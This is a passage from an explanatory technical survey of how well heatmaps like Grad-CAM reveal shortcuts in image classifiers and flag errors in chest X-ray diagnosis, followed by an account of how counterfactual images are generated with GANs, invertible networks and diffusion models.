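Shortcuts offer a more practical test, because finding them is one of the main reasons for using heatmaps. In a favourable example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles. Testing the network on other pictures from the same search engine didn't expose the shortcut, because it did well on them. On a separate test set, it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% after the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set.

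The improvement shows that the imbalance in the data mattered, but not that the researchers needed heatmaps to find it, because the errors followed the same pattern and the researchers had no comparison group working without heatmaps. The conditions were also favourable, since the shortcut occupied a visible region, appeared in nearly every picture and was easy to name. The heatmaps marked only the location, so the researchers had to infer that the network was using gender.

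A shortcut is harder to notice if it lies on the object being classified. In Ahmed and Syfullah's eight example photographs of hand signs, the heatmaps always peaked on the hand, even in front of colourful lockers or a whiteboard covered in writing. The network's accuracy was 96.4% when the same people appeared in the training and test pictures, but 85.2% when the test used six people who were not in the training pictures. The network may have partly learned what particular people's hands look like. A heatmap that peaks on the hand is equally consistent with recognising the person's hand and recognising the sign.

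### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

Researchers who plant a shortcut can check whether a heatmap reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim planted one in the backgrounds of dog photographs. Several heatmap methods could reveal it to the researchers, who knew what to look for, but users had trouble diagnosing the model's errors with the heatmaps.

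Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a shortcut to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

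To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to the affected class j, and measured how often the answer changed to j:

shortcut score = P(answer with shortcut = j, given that answer without shortcut ≠ j)

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

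They tested four kinds of heatmap, but not Grad-CAM: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used SSIM to compare heatmaps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap marked only the shortcut. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Should be | Hospital tag | Background blur |
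|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and ideal heatmap, shortcut present | high | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, shortcut absent | low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, shortcut present | low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag reasonably well when it was present, but they largely missed the blur. Even an ideal heatmap for the blur would mark the background, and most people would conclude that the network used the scenery rather than its sharpness. Grad-CAM has the same limitation because it also shows only locations.

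The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to dog photographs, the normal network's heatmaps were almost as similar to the ideal heatmap (0.73–0.81) as the shortcut network's were (0.71–0.88). A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps for pictures without the shortcut don't warn the user about it. But in the tag experiment, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps for these pictures was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by their own scale. This difference could come from the shortcut or from noisy gradients. Comparing two normal networks trained from different random weights would help separate these explanations.

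They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, and influence functions, which list the training pictures that most affected an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

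| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower the rating of the shortcut network. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected it. SmoothGrad had some effect. Its users rated the shortcut network 3 and the normal network 4, while participants with no explanation or warning rated both 4. Adebayo and colleagues don't count this as detection because 3 is the midpoint of the scale. The heatmaps seem to have made people more doubtful without giving them enough reason to reject the network.

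Users can test the hospital tag as a concept with TCAV only if they already suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Their advice for heatmaps has a similar condition. To confirm that a network uses a visible shortcut, an engineer needs pictures that contain the shortcut and must make the heatmap for the class it points to. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose those pictures or that class.

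### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that an explanation can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people don't notice it. They replace the human viewer with a detector, a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The EDS is the detector's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

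The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from shortcut networks, an ideal detector's average loss is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. D is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real detectors often fell short of this ideal, which is why Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead.

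They also criticise the earlier similarity measures. In a simulation with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal heatmap, compared with 1.000 for a perfect method. The EDS separated the two more clearly, giving 0.512 for noise and 0.823 for the perfect method.

For each shortcut, they trained 200 networks to name simple computer-generated shapes, 100 with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the detectors on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested them on the other 30. They used integrated gradients for the heatmaps, so these results don't directly concern Grad-CAM either. The table gives the EDS for two collections of shapes, the flat dSprites and the three-dimensional 3dshapes.

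| Shapes and shortcut | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The results favour heatmaps and influential examples over extracted concepts. By contrast, a different concept method did best in Adebayo and colleagues' user study. On 3dshapes, the detector recognised shortcut networks from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the pictures came from unaffected classes and didn't contain the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have helped a person detect the shortcut.

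The shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense, because the detector had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same shortcut. An engineer checking a single classifier has no such examples. The detector may also have picked up side effects of the altered training data unrelated to the shortcut's location. A high EDS therefore shows that the heatmaps differ consistently between the two kinds of network, but not that they are faithful or that a person could use them.

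### Highlighting a marker that isn't there

In their simulation, Cardozo and colleagues decided that when a picture from the affected class lacks the shortcut, a perfect heatmap should mark where the stripe would have been. Highlighting that empty spot therefore counts as detecting the shortcut. But if a heatmap is supposed to show what raised the score, the highlight may be a mistake, because a missing stripe can't have raised it.

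How to interpret a highlighted corner depends on the class. Suppose a network has learned a shortcut: cat photographs have a marker in the corner and dog photographs don't. In a dog photograph, a feature map that responds to an empty corner might have a value of 3 there and a weight of 0.5 for "dog". It then contributes 1.5 to the Grad-CAM heatmap, which highlights the corner. If the empty corner did raise the dog score, the heatmap is faithful and also shows where the marker would be.

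In a cat photograph without the marker, a bright corner in the heatmap for "cat" is harder to justify, because the missing marker is evidence against "cat" in this network. The corner may light up only because of Grad-CAM's averaging error, since the same feature supported "cat" elsewhere in the picture. The highlight would then reveal the shortcut's position by accident, or be unrelated to the shortcut. Heatmap peaks at the marker's usual position in nearly every unmarked picture would be consistent with either reading.

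Other methods may not highlight the corner even though the network's prediction depends on what is there. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline image assigns a value of zero to a black corner, whether or not a marker there would have changed the prediction.

If pasting the marker into the corner raises the cat score much more than pasting in a plain patch of the same size, the network uses the marker. Making the same heatmaps with a network trained on unmarked pictures would show whether the bright corner is related to the shortcut.

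## How heatmaps compare with radiologists' markings

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know what the network has learned, but the fault they study is artificial. Chest X-rays let them study real faults, because radiologists have marked the disease in thousands of them and classifiers still get many wrong. Agreement with the markings measures how plausible a heatmap is, but not how faithfully it shows what the classifier used.

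### Early benchmarks

CheXlocalize, a benchmark from 2021, uses X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. To measure human performance, three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers trained convolutional networks on image labels alone and compared seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% below the radiologists'.

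Heatmaps did worst on lung lesions, with a hit rate 65.9% below the radiologists'. They generally did worse on small or complicated shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. They did better than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation (filled lung tissue) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), when the researchers measured overlap with the reference outlines instead of hits. Researchers still use these markings. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), for example, uses them to compare Grad-CAM with the heatmaps of a network that classifies X-rays patch by patch.

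A comparison with radiologists shows how far heatmaps fall short of experts, but not whether they do better than a trivial guess. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) made such a guess by averaging all the markings in their training and validation data, which gives the same map for every X-ray. They scored each map by its precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the marking), averaged over cut-offs that capture more and more of the marking. A perfect map scores 1.

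For pneumothorax, the average map scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it. For pneumonia, the average map scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM. Pneumonia often appears in similar places, so a heatmap can overlap with it fairly well even if it is the same for every patient. Networks trained on the markings scored much higher, with 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks to anyone who mainly wants to locate the disease.

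XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions of the image, was the only method that located disease better than the average map. But it was among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned. It failed the weight randomization test on both datasets, while Grad-CAM passed it on both.

Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability. They trained two Inception v3 networks on the same X-rays from different starting weights, then used SSIM to compare the two heatmaps for each test X-ray. Grad-CAM scored below their pass mark of 0.5 for pneumothorax and above it for pneumonia. Neither result is precise, because the pass mark is just the middle of the scale and SSIM counts two blank patches as identical. Two networks trained to outline pneumothorax agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.976.

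Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful heatmaps should then differ, so poor repeatability doesn't prove that either heatmap is wrong. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025), the overlap between heatmap peaks and expert markings varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, but the networks' accuracy varied too. Poor repeatability does mean that a hospital cannot assume the heatmaps it checked before an update will look the same afterwards.

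Later studies were also discouraging. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, found no method that met all four of their criteria on images of bones and joints. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays in ways that experts struggled to notice, and found that popular heatmaps only weakly tracked the changes in the prediction.

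### Three hospital systems

A hospital that installs a classifier has no radiologists' markings for its new patients, but it needs to know when a particular answer is probably wrong. Many people hope that a heatmap in an odd place will be a warning sign. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a large test of this idea.

DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were trained on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both networks were tested on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford, and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pair of an X-ray and a finding counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. The Stanford and Hanoi labels reflect the consensus of several radiologists. The NIH labels come from written reports and contain more mistakes.

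A network flags a finding when its score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers had set using NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect. The thresholds also transferred badly. DenseNet-121 flagged 42.4% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it scored a Stanford X-ray with edema higher than one without about 83% of the time.

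The table shows how often the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the radiologists' marking.

| Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 520 findings from CheXlocalize | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all 827 marked findings | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| NIH, 191 findings | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Hanoi, 1,243 findings | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

The rates for the three sites are not strictly comparable, because the Stanford markings are outlines and the others are boxes. Hit rates also differed widely between findings, which the overall rates don't show. DenseNet-121's heatmaps had a hit rate of 0.964 for an enlarged heart at NIH, but 0.053 for thickening of the membrane around the lungs in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, while the thickened membrane can be a narrow strip. DenseNet-121's last feature maps had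 only 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covered a 32-by-32-pixel area of the 320-by-320-pixel X-ray.

The comparison with radiologists is also somewhat unfair to the heatmaps, because the 520 findings include some that the network missed. Among the Stanford findings that DenseNet-121 flagged, the hit rate was 0.687, still well below the radiologists' 0.888. The transformer's hit rate fell to 0.151 when the researchers counted only flagged findings. They regard Grad-CAM as a weak explanation method for this network, so we can learn little from its misses about where the transformer found its evidence.

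### When the heatmap misses the lesion

A heatmap may miss the lesion a radiologist marked for at least two reasons. The classifier may have used the lesion while the heatmap put the evidence in the wrong place, or the classifier may have used something else and the heatmap correctly shows this. Hit rates cannot distinguish between these causes, and an engineer who assumes the wrong one might ignore a real shortcut or reject a sound classifier.

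Pneumothorax is a realistic example of the second cause. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the area that the radiologist marked. Kina and Petersen's network relied on this cue. A faithful heatmap for such a network would highlight the tube and count as a miss. Other cues have no clear location. For example, an X-ray taken with a portable machine suggests that the patient was already in hospital, which may make pneumonia more likely.

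In CheXlocalize, DenseNet-121 recognised X-rays with support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, almost perfectly, but the peak of its heatmap fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have recognised patients who typically need such devices rather than the devices themselves, or Grad-CAM may be too coarse to locate thin tubes. Covering the devices and measuring how far the network's score falls would help to distinguish between these explanations.

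### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong flag?

To use heatmaps as a warning signal, Chapagai and colleagues needed a number that a computer could calculate without a radiologist. They chose anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the chest region) / (share of the picture that the chest region covers)

If the chest region covers half of the X-ray and contains 80% of the heatmap's brightness, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniformly bright heatmap has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the X-ray adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. A segmentation program outlines the lungs and heart, and the researchers draw a slightly wider region around both. On average, more than 96% of the area that radiologists had marked lay inside this chest region, so a heatmap that is bright elsewhere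 looks suspicious.

They set out three hypotheses before the analysis:

- **H1:** At a new hospital, heatmaps for the same finding concentrate less on the chest.
- **H2:** Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong flags.
- **H3:** At a new hospital, adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes errors easier to detect.

H1 held for DenseNet-121 only when the researchers analyzed each finding separately. At Stanford, five of six findings had less concentrated heatmaps than at NIH, and in Hanoi four of ten did. No finding had more concentrated heatmaps at either site. For the transformer, enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others. A hospital could use such shifts to notice that its X-rays differ from the training data, but not to decide whether the classifier has become less reliable.

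For H2, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and guessing gives 0.5. They compared enrichment with the margin, a simple confidence measure equal to the distance between the network's score and the threshold. For H3, they combined the margin with a second confidence measure, the agreement between the network's answers for an X-ray and its mirror image. They calibrated this combined detector on NIH data, once without enrichment and once with it.

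| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Combined, without enrichment | Combined, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
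| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment performed close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still performed better. Adding enrichment to the combined detector changed the AUC for flags by between −0.023 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site when the detector is calibrated at the training hospital.

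In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of false alarms slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Enrichment is a crude summary, because a heatmap on the healthy lung can have the same enrichment as one on the diseased lung. A finer measure might detect more errors, and the researchers suggest that disagreement between explanation methods may be worth testing. Mistakes in the NIH labels may also have hidden a real difference there, because some "wrong" flags probably marked disease that the written reports had left out. But enrichment did no better than guessing at Stanford, where several radiologists had agreed on the labels. Grad-CAM's weakness on transformers does not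 explain the result for ViT-B/16 either, because enrichment calculated from LIME and SHAP also stayed between 0.470 and 0.544.

### The reversal between hospitals

For DenseNet-121, adding enrichment made the combined detector clearly worse in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at equal confidence, so the calibration gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heatmaps were more often correct, so the weight had the wrong sign. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the two sites, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

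The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. At NIH, the typical enrichment of a flag was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind, every heart flag has higher enrichment than every infiltration flag, and enrichment is unrelated to correctness within each group. If 60 heart flags and 30 infiltration flags are correct at the first hospital, enrichment has an AUC of 0.65 across all its flags. If those counts are swapped at the second, the AUC there is 0.35. The relation reverses only because heart flags are correct more often at the first hospital and infiltration flags are correct more often at the second.

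The real data fit this account. When Chapagai and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each finding, DenseNet-121's median was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the overall values of 0.484 and 0.618. A separate rule for each finding would avoid the problem but would have little signal to use, because enrichment beat guessing in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the main results, and many of the groups were small. The sites also differed in label quality and in how staff took the X-rays, so the mix of findings may not fully explain the difference between them.

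Recalibrating the detector with labelled X-rays from Hanoi gave enrichment a positive weight, but the gain for DenseNet-121's flags was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance. Local labels helped more with findings the networks had missed. At Stanford, adding enrichment after recalibration raised the AUC for detecting missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives, probably because the network had detected some evidence of disease, but too little to reach the threshold. A hospital with enough labelled X-rays to exploit this could also use them to correct the threshold, which Chapagai and colleagues consider the better use.

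### When the heatmap marks the lesion

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, such as DenseNet-121, the class activation map breaks the class score down by location. A bright spot on the heatmap therefore gives no additional reason to believe the diagnosis, although it can look like independent support. For example, if the shadow of a rib activates the features that the network uses to recognise a lung nodule, the same activations raise the nodule score and brighten the heatmap at the rib. The bright spot then shows where the error arose.

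The score determines only the total evidence, so the location of that evidence could have added information. Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin, with a rank correlation between -0.15 and 0.15. But enrichment did not help detect errors, because the evidence behind wrong flags also lay in the chest. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had a value below 1.

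A heatmap can mark a real lesion even when the diagnosis is wrong. Pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue can both appear as a pale area on an X-ray. If the classifier reports pneumonia in a patient with collapsed tissue, a faithful heatmap still marks the diseased area. A radiologist has to judge what the marked area is to catch the error, because measures of location only cover where it is. Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to work with the heatmaps, so their results don't show whether a trained reader could learn more from them.

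## How counterfactual images are made

A counterfactual image of a diseased lung would show the same lung with its tissue altered enough to change the classifier's prediction, whereas a heatmap only marks the diseased part. To make a counterfactual image, a program searches for a picture that stays close to the original, looks real and leads the classifier to make the other prediction.

### The objective and adversarial examples

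Let x be the original picture, f the classifier and y′ the target class, which is the answer the edited picture should get. The program looks for the picture x′ that minimizes

L(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x), where x′ must be a realistic image

L is the classifier's loss for the target class. A common choice is −log P(y′), which is zero when the classifier is certain of the target class and grows as the probability of that class falls. The distance d can be the sum of the differences between the pixels of the two images, and λ sets how much closeness counts.

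Suppose a two-class classifier gives one edited picture a target probability of 0.9 at a distance of 5, and another a target probability of 0.6 at a distance of 1. Both edits change the predicted class. The method picks the picture with the lower total, which is the negative natural log of the target probability plus λ times the distance. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.36 and 0.56, so it picks the first picture. With λ = 0.2, they are 1.11 and 0.71, so it picks the second. Whether the user sees a strong change or a slight one therefore depends on λ, and nothing in the classifier determines the right value.

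Realism is harder to put into a formula. If the program ignores it and simply adjusts pixels, it usually finds an adversarial example, a change too small to see that flips the answer. Oueslati and colleagues illustrate this with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

x_adv = x − η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y′))

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount η in whichever direction lowers the loss. These steps add up across the 150,528 values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the target score has a slope of 0.001 or −0.001 with respect to each value, and each value moves by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by about 1.5.

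An adversarial example satisfies both terms of the formula, and it correctly shows a change that would have altered the classifier's answer. But it explains little, because the two pictures look identical to a viewer. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) note in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that the same attack produces visible, meaningful changes when the classifier has been trained to resist attacks. Such robust classifiers tend to be less accurate, however, and a company that wants to understand its existing classifier gains little from explanations of a different one. Most methods therefore leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the kinds of edits the program can make.

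### Swapped regions and latent codes

Borrowing an edit from a real photograph is one way to keep it realistic. Goyal and colleagues take a second photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class and replace cells in the first photograph's feature maps with cells from the second's. They repeatedly make the replacement that most raises the target class's score, until the predicted class changes. A 7 by 7 grid gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first replacements. The method highlights the matching regions in both photographs, such as the beaks of an auklet and a cormorant, but doesn't produce a picture of an auklet with a cormorant's beak. The explanation also depends on which second photograph the researchers choose.

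Generative models can produce the counterfactual image. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn codes into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. With either model, the program searches for a new code instead of new pixels. Since the model has learned to produce plausible pictures, a small change to the code tends to alter something visible, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

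*Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, which trains a GAN to explain a particular classifier. Training penalises the generator if the classifier responds differently to a reconstructed picture than to the original. StylEx then changes individual numbers in the picture's latent code to find those that most affect the class probability. A person still has to look at the pictures and name what changed.

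A short code cannot hold every detail of a photograph, so the decoder loses some of them even without an edit. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) used DiVE, an earlier method that searches for latent codes, to add or remove smiles in portraits. With its original settings, DiVE changed the classifier's answer for only 44.6% of the pictures. With 100 search steps, this rose to 92.0%, but the share of edited faces that a face recognition network matched to the original person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%.

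### Invertible networks

An invertible network avoids this loss of detail. It turns a picture x into a list of features z = φ(x), and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns the features back into exactly the same picture. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) adds a linear classifier to such a network, with the score w · z + b. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other.

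Suppose a picture has the features z = (1, 2), the weights are w = (3, −1), and b is zero. The score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. To lower it, the program takes a step of α times w, which changes the score by α(w · w), where w · w = 9 + 1 = 10. With α = −0.2, the new features are

z′ = (1, 2) − 0.2 × (3, −1) = (0.4, 2.2)

and the score is 3 × 0.4 − 2.2 = −1. Running the network backward from z′ produces the counterfactual image. A step with α = −0.1 would have brought the score exactly to zero, the boundary between the two classes.

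This method needs no search, and because the same network classifies the original and produces the edited picture, no separate generator can distort the result. Sixt and colleagues built such a network for computer-generated pictures of two abstract animals, which it told apart with 96.7% accuracy, and later showed its counterfactuals to people. The method works only if the classifier is invertible, and most are not. Moving along w is the shortest way across the boundary in feature space, but the resulting picture isn't necessarily the closest to the original or the most realistic, because the inverse produces a picture for any list of features, including lists that no real photograph would give.

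The program can also change one feature at a time. In the example, changing only the first feature gives z′ = (1/3, 2), and changing only the second gives z′ = (1, 4). Both have a score of −1, so one decision has two simple counterfactuals. Bender and Morik (2026) use this arithmetic in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* to make several counterfactuals for each picture. Their method, DiDAE, moves the codes of a large pretrained image model along directions that ideally correspond to single traits, and a separate decoder turns the results into pictures. It produced about 12 face pictures per second. For an ordinary classifier, though, they first fit a linear model that imitates the classifier using the codes, and the arithmetic is exact only for that linear model.

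### Diffusion step by step

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise from pictures. During training, random noise gradually drowns out each picture:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. At a step where α_t is 0.64, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. The model learns to undo this process one step at a time. It can then create a new picture from pure noise, or start from a partly noisy photograph and fill in new detail while keeping the overall layout.

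Jeanneret and colleagues were the first to use diffusion models for counterfactual images. Their method, DiME, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original picture, up to step 60 of 200.
2. Take the current clean version of the picture, which at the start is the original itself. Compute how its pixels should change to lower a loss with three parts: the classifier's loss for the target class, the perceptual distance from the original, and a small penalty for pixel differences. Perceptual distance compares the features that a network extracts from the two pictures.
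3. Remove one step of noise and shift the result in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Remove all the remaining noise from a copy, without guidance, to get a new clean version.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, start again with a higher weight on the classifier's loss. The weights are 8, 10 and 15.

In symbols, step 3 is

z_{t−1} = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · g + new noise with variance Σ(z_t)

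where μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and g is the guidance. An exact g would require passing the gradient back through every denoising step of the clean version, which takes too much memory. DiME instead divides the gradient for the clean picture by √α_t.

Step 4 is necessary because the classifier learned from clean pictures and responds erratically to noisy ones. Ordinary guided diffusion uses a classifier trained on noisy pictures, but retraining would replace the classifier that the user wants explained. Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with alternatives by flip rate, the share of edited pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. DiME had a flip rate of 97.9%. Applying the smile classifier directly to noisy pictures gave 19.7%, and using the gradient of the original picture at every step,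 which avoids noise but ignores the edits made so far, gave 70.0%. With no guidance, the flip rate was still 8.6%, which suggests that the generator can introduce changes of its own.

Step 4 also makes DiME slow. The first round uses the diffusion model 60 times, the next 59 times, and so on, for a total of about 1,800 uses per picture.

### Faster or more reliable guidance

FastDiME replaces step 4 with a single estimate. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current picture, and solving the noise formula for x gives a clean version:

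x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

In the earlier example, the noisy pixel was 0.94. If the model predicts a noise value of 0.4 instead of the true 0.5, the estimate is (0.94 − 0.24)/0.8 = 0.875 instead of 0.8. At a step where α_t is 0.04, the same 0.1 error in the noise value would shift the estimate by 0.49. The classifier's guidance is therefore least reliable early on, when the program makes the largest changes. FastDiME also limits edits to areas where the current version already differs from the original.

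*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* presents ACE, a method that starts from an adversarial attack. Before each classification, ACE adds a little noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. This filter wipes out the fine patterns that ordinary attacks rely on, so the attack can succeed only by changing features that survive the filter, such as the shape of a mouth. On small portraits, ACE uses only 5 of 50 noise steps, so it can pass exact gradients back through the filter. The filter may also alter details unrelated to the classification, such as the hair. In a second stage, ACE marks where the edited picture differs most from the original, restores everything else, and blends the two parts.

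*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DVCE, which adds a second, robust classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), DVCE compares the gradients of the two classifiers and, if the angle between them is too large, turns the gradient of the classifier being explained toward that of the robust one. The 2022 paper reports that DVCE makes more realistic images than two earlier methods. But when the two classifiers disagree strongly, the edit mostly follows the robust one, so the image partly explains the wrong model and could hide a shortcut that only the classifier being explained uses.

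Latent diffusion methods add and remove noise in the compressed code of an autoencoder, which saves time and memory. At each step, they estimate the clean code, decode it into an image and pass the image to the classifier for guidance. In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) found that using this guidance directly generally produced adversarial examples for scanned documents. They adopted a filter from an earlier method, LDCE, which uses what the diffusion model has learned about the classes. The filter compares the direction in which the diffusion model would change each patch with the direction of the classifier's guidance, and drops the guidance where the two differ too much. Like DVCE's robust classifier, this filter can suppress real but unusual reasons for a decision.

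Document classifiers often respond to a page's overall layout or font, so counterfactual edits tended to alter the whole page. Saifullah and colleagues therefore go through the finished counterfactual patch by patch and restore the original wherever the classifier doesn't need the change to predict the target class.

### Measures of success

A method can raise its flip rate by making larger or stranger edits, so researchers also measure closeness and realism.

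| Measure | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of edited pictures that get the target class | higher |
| Pixel distance | Average difference between the pixel values of the two pictures | lower |
| Face similarity | Cosine similarity between a face recognition network's codes for the two pictures | higher |
| Attributes changed | Average number of labelled traits, such as glasses or hair colour, that change according to another network | lower |
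| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Difference between the edited pictures and the originals as groups | lower |
| sFID (split FID) | The same, but with a separate group of unedited pictures | lower |

The first four look at one picture at a time. FID extracts features from all the pictures with a standard image network and compares their means and covariances. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

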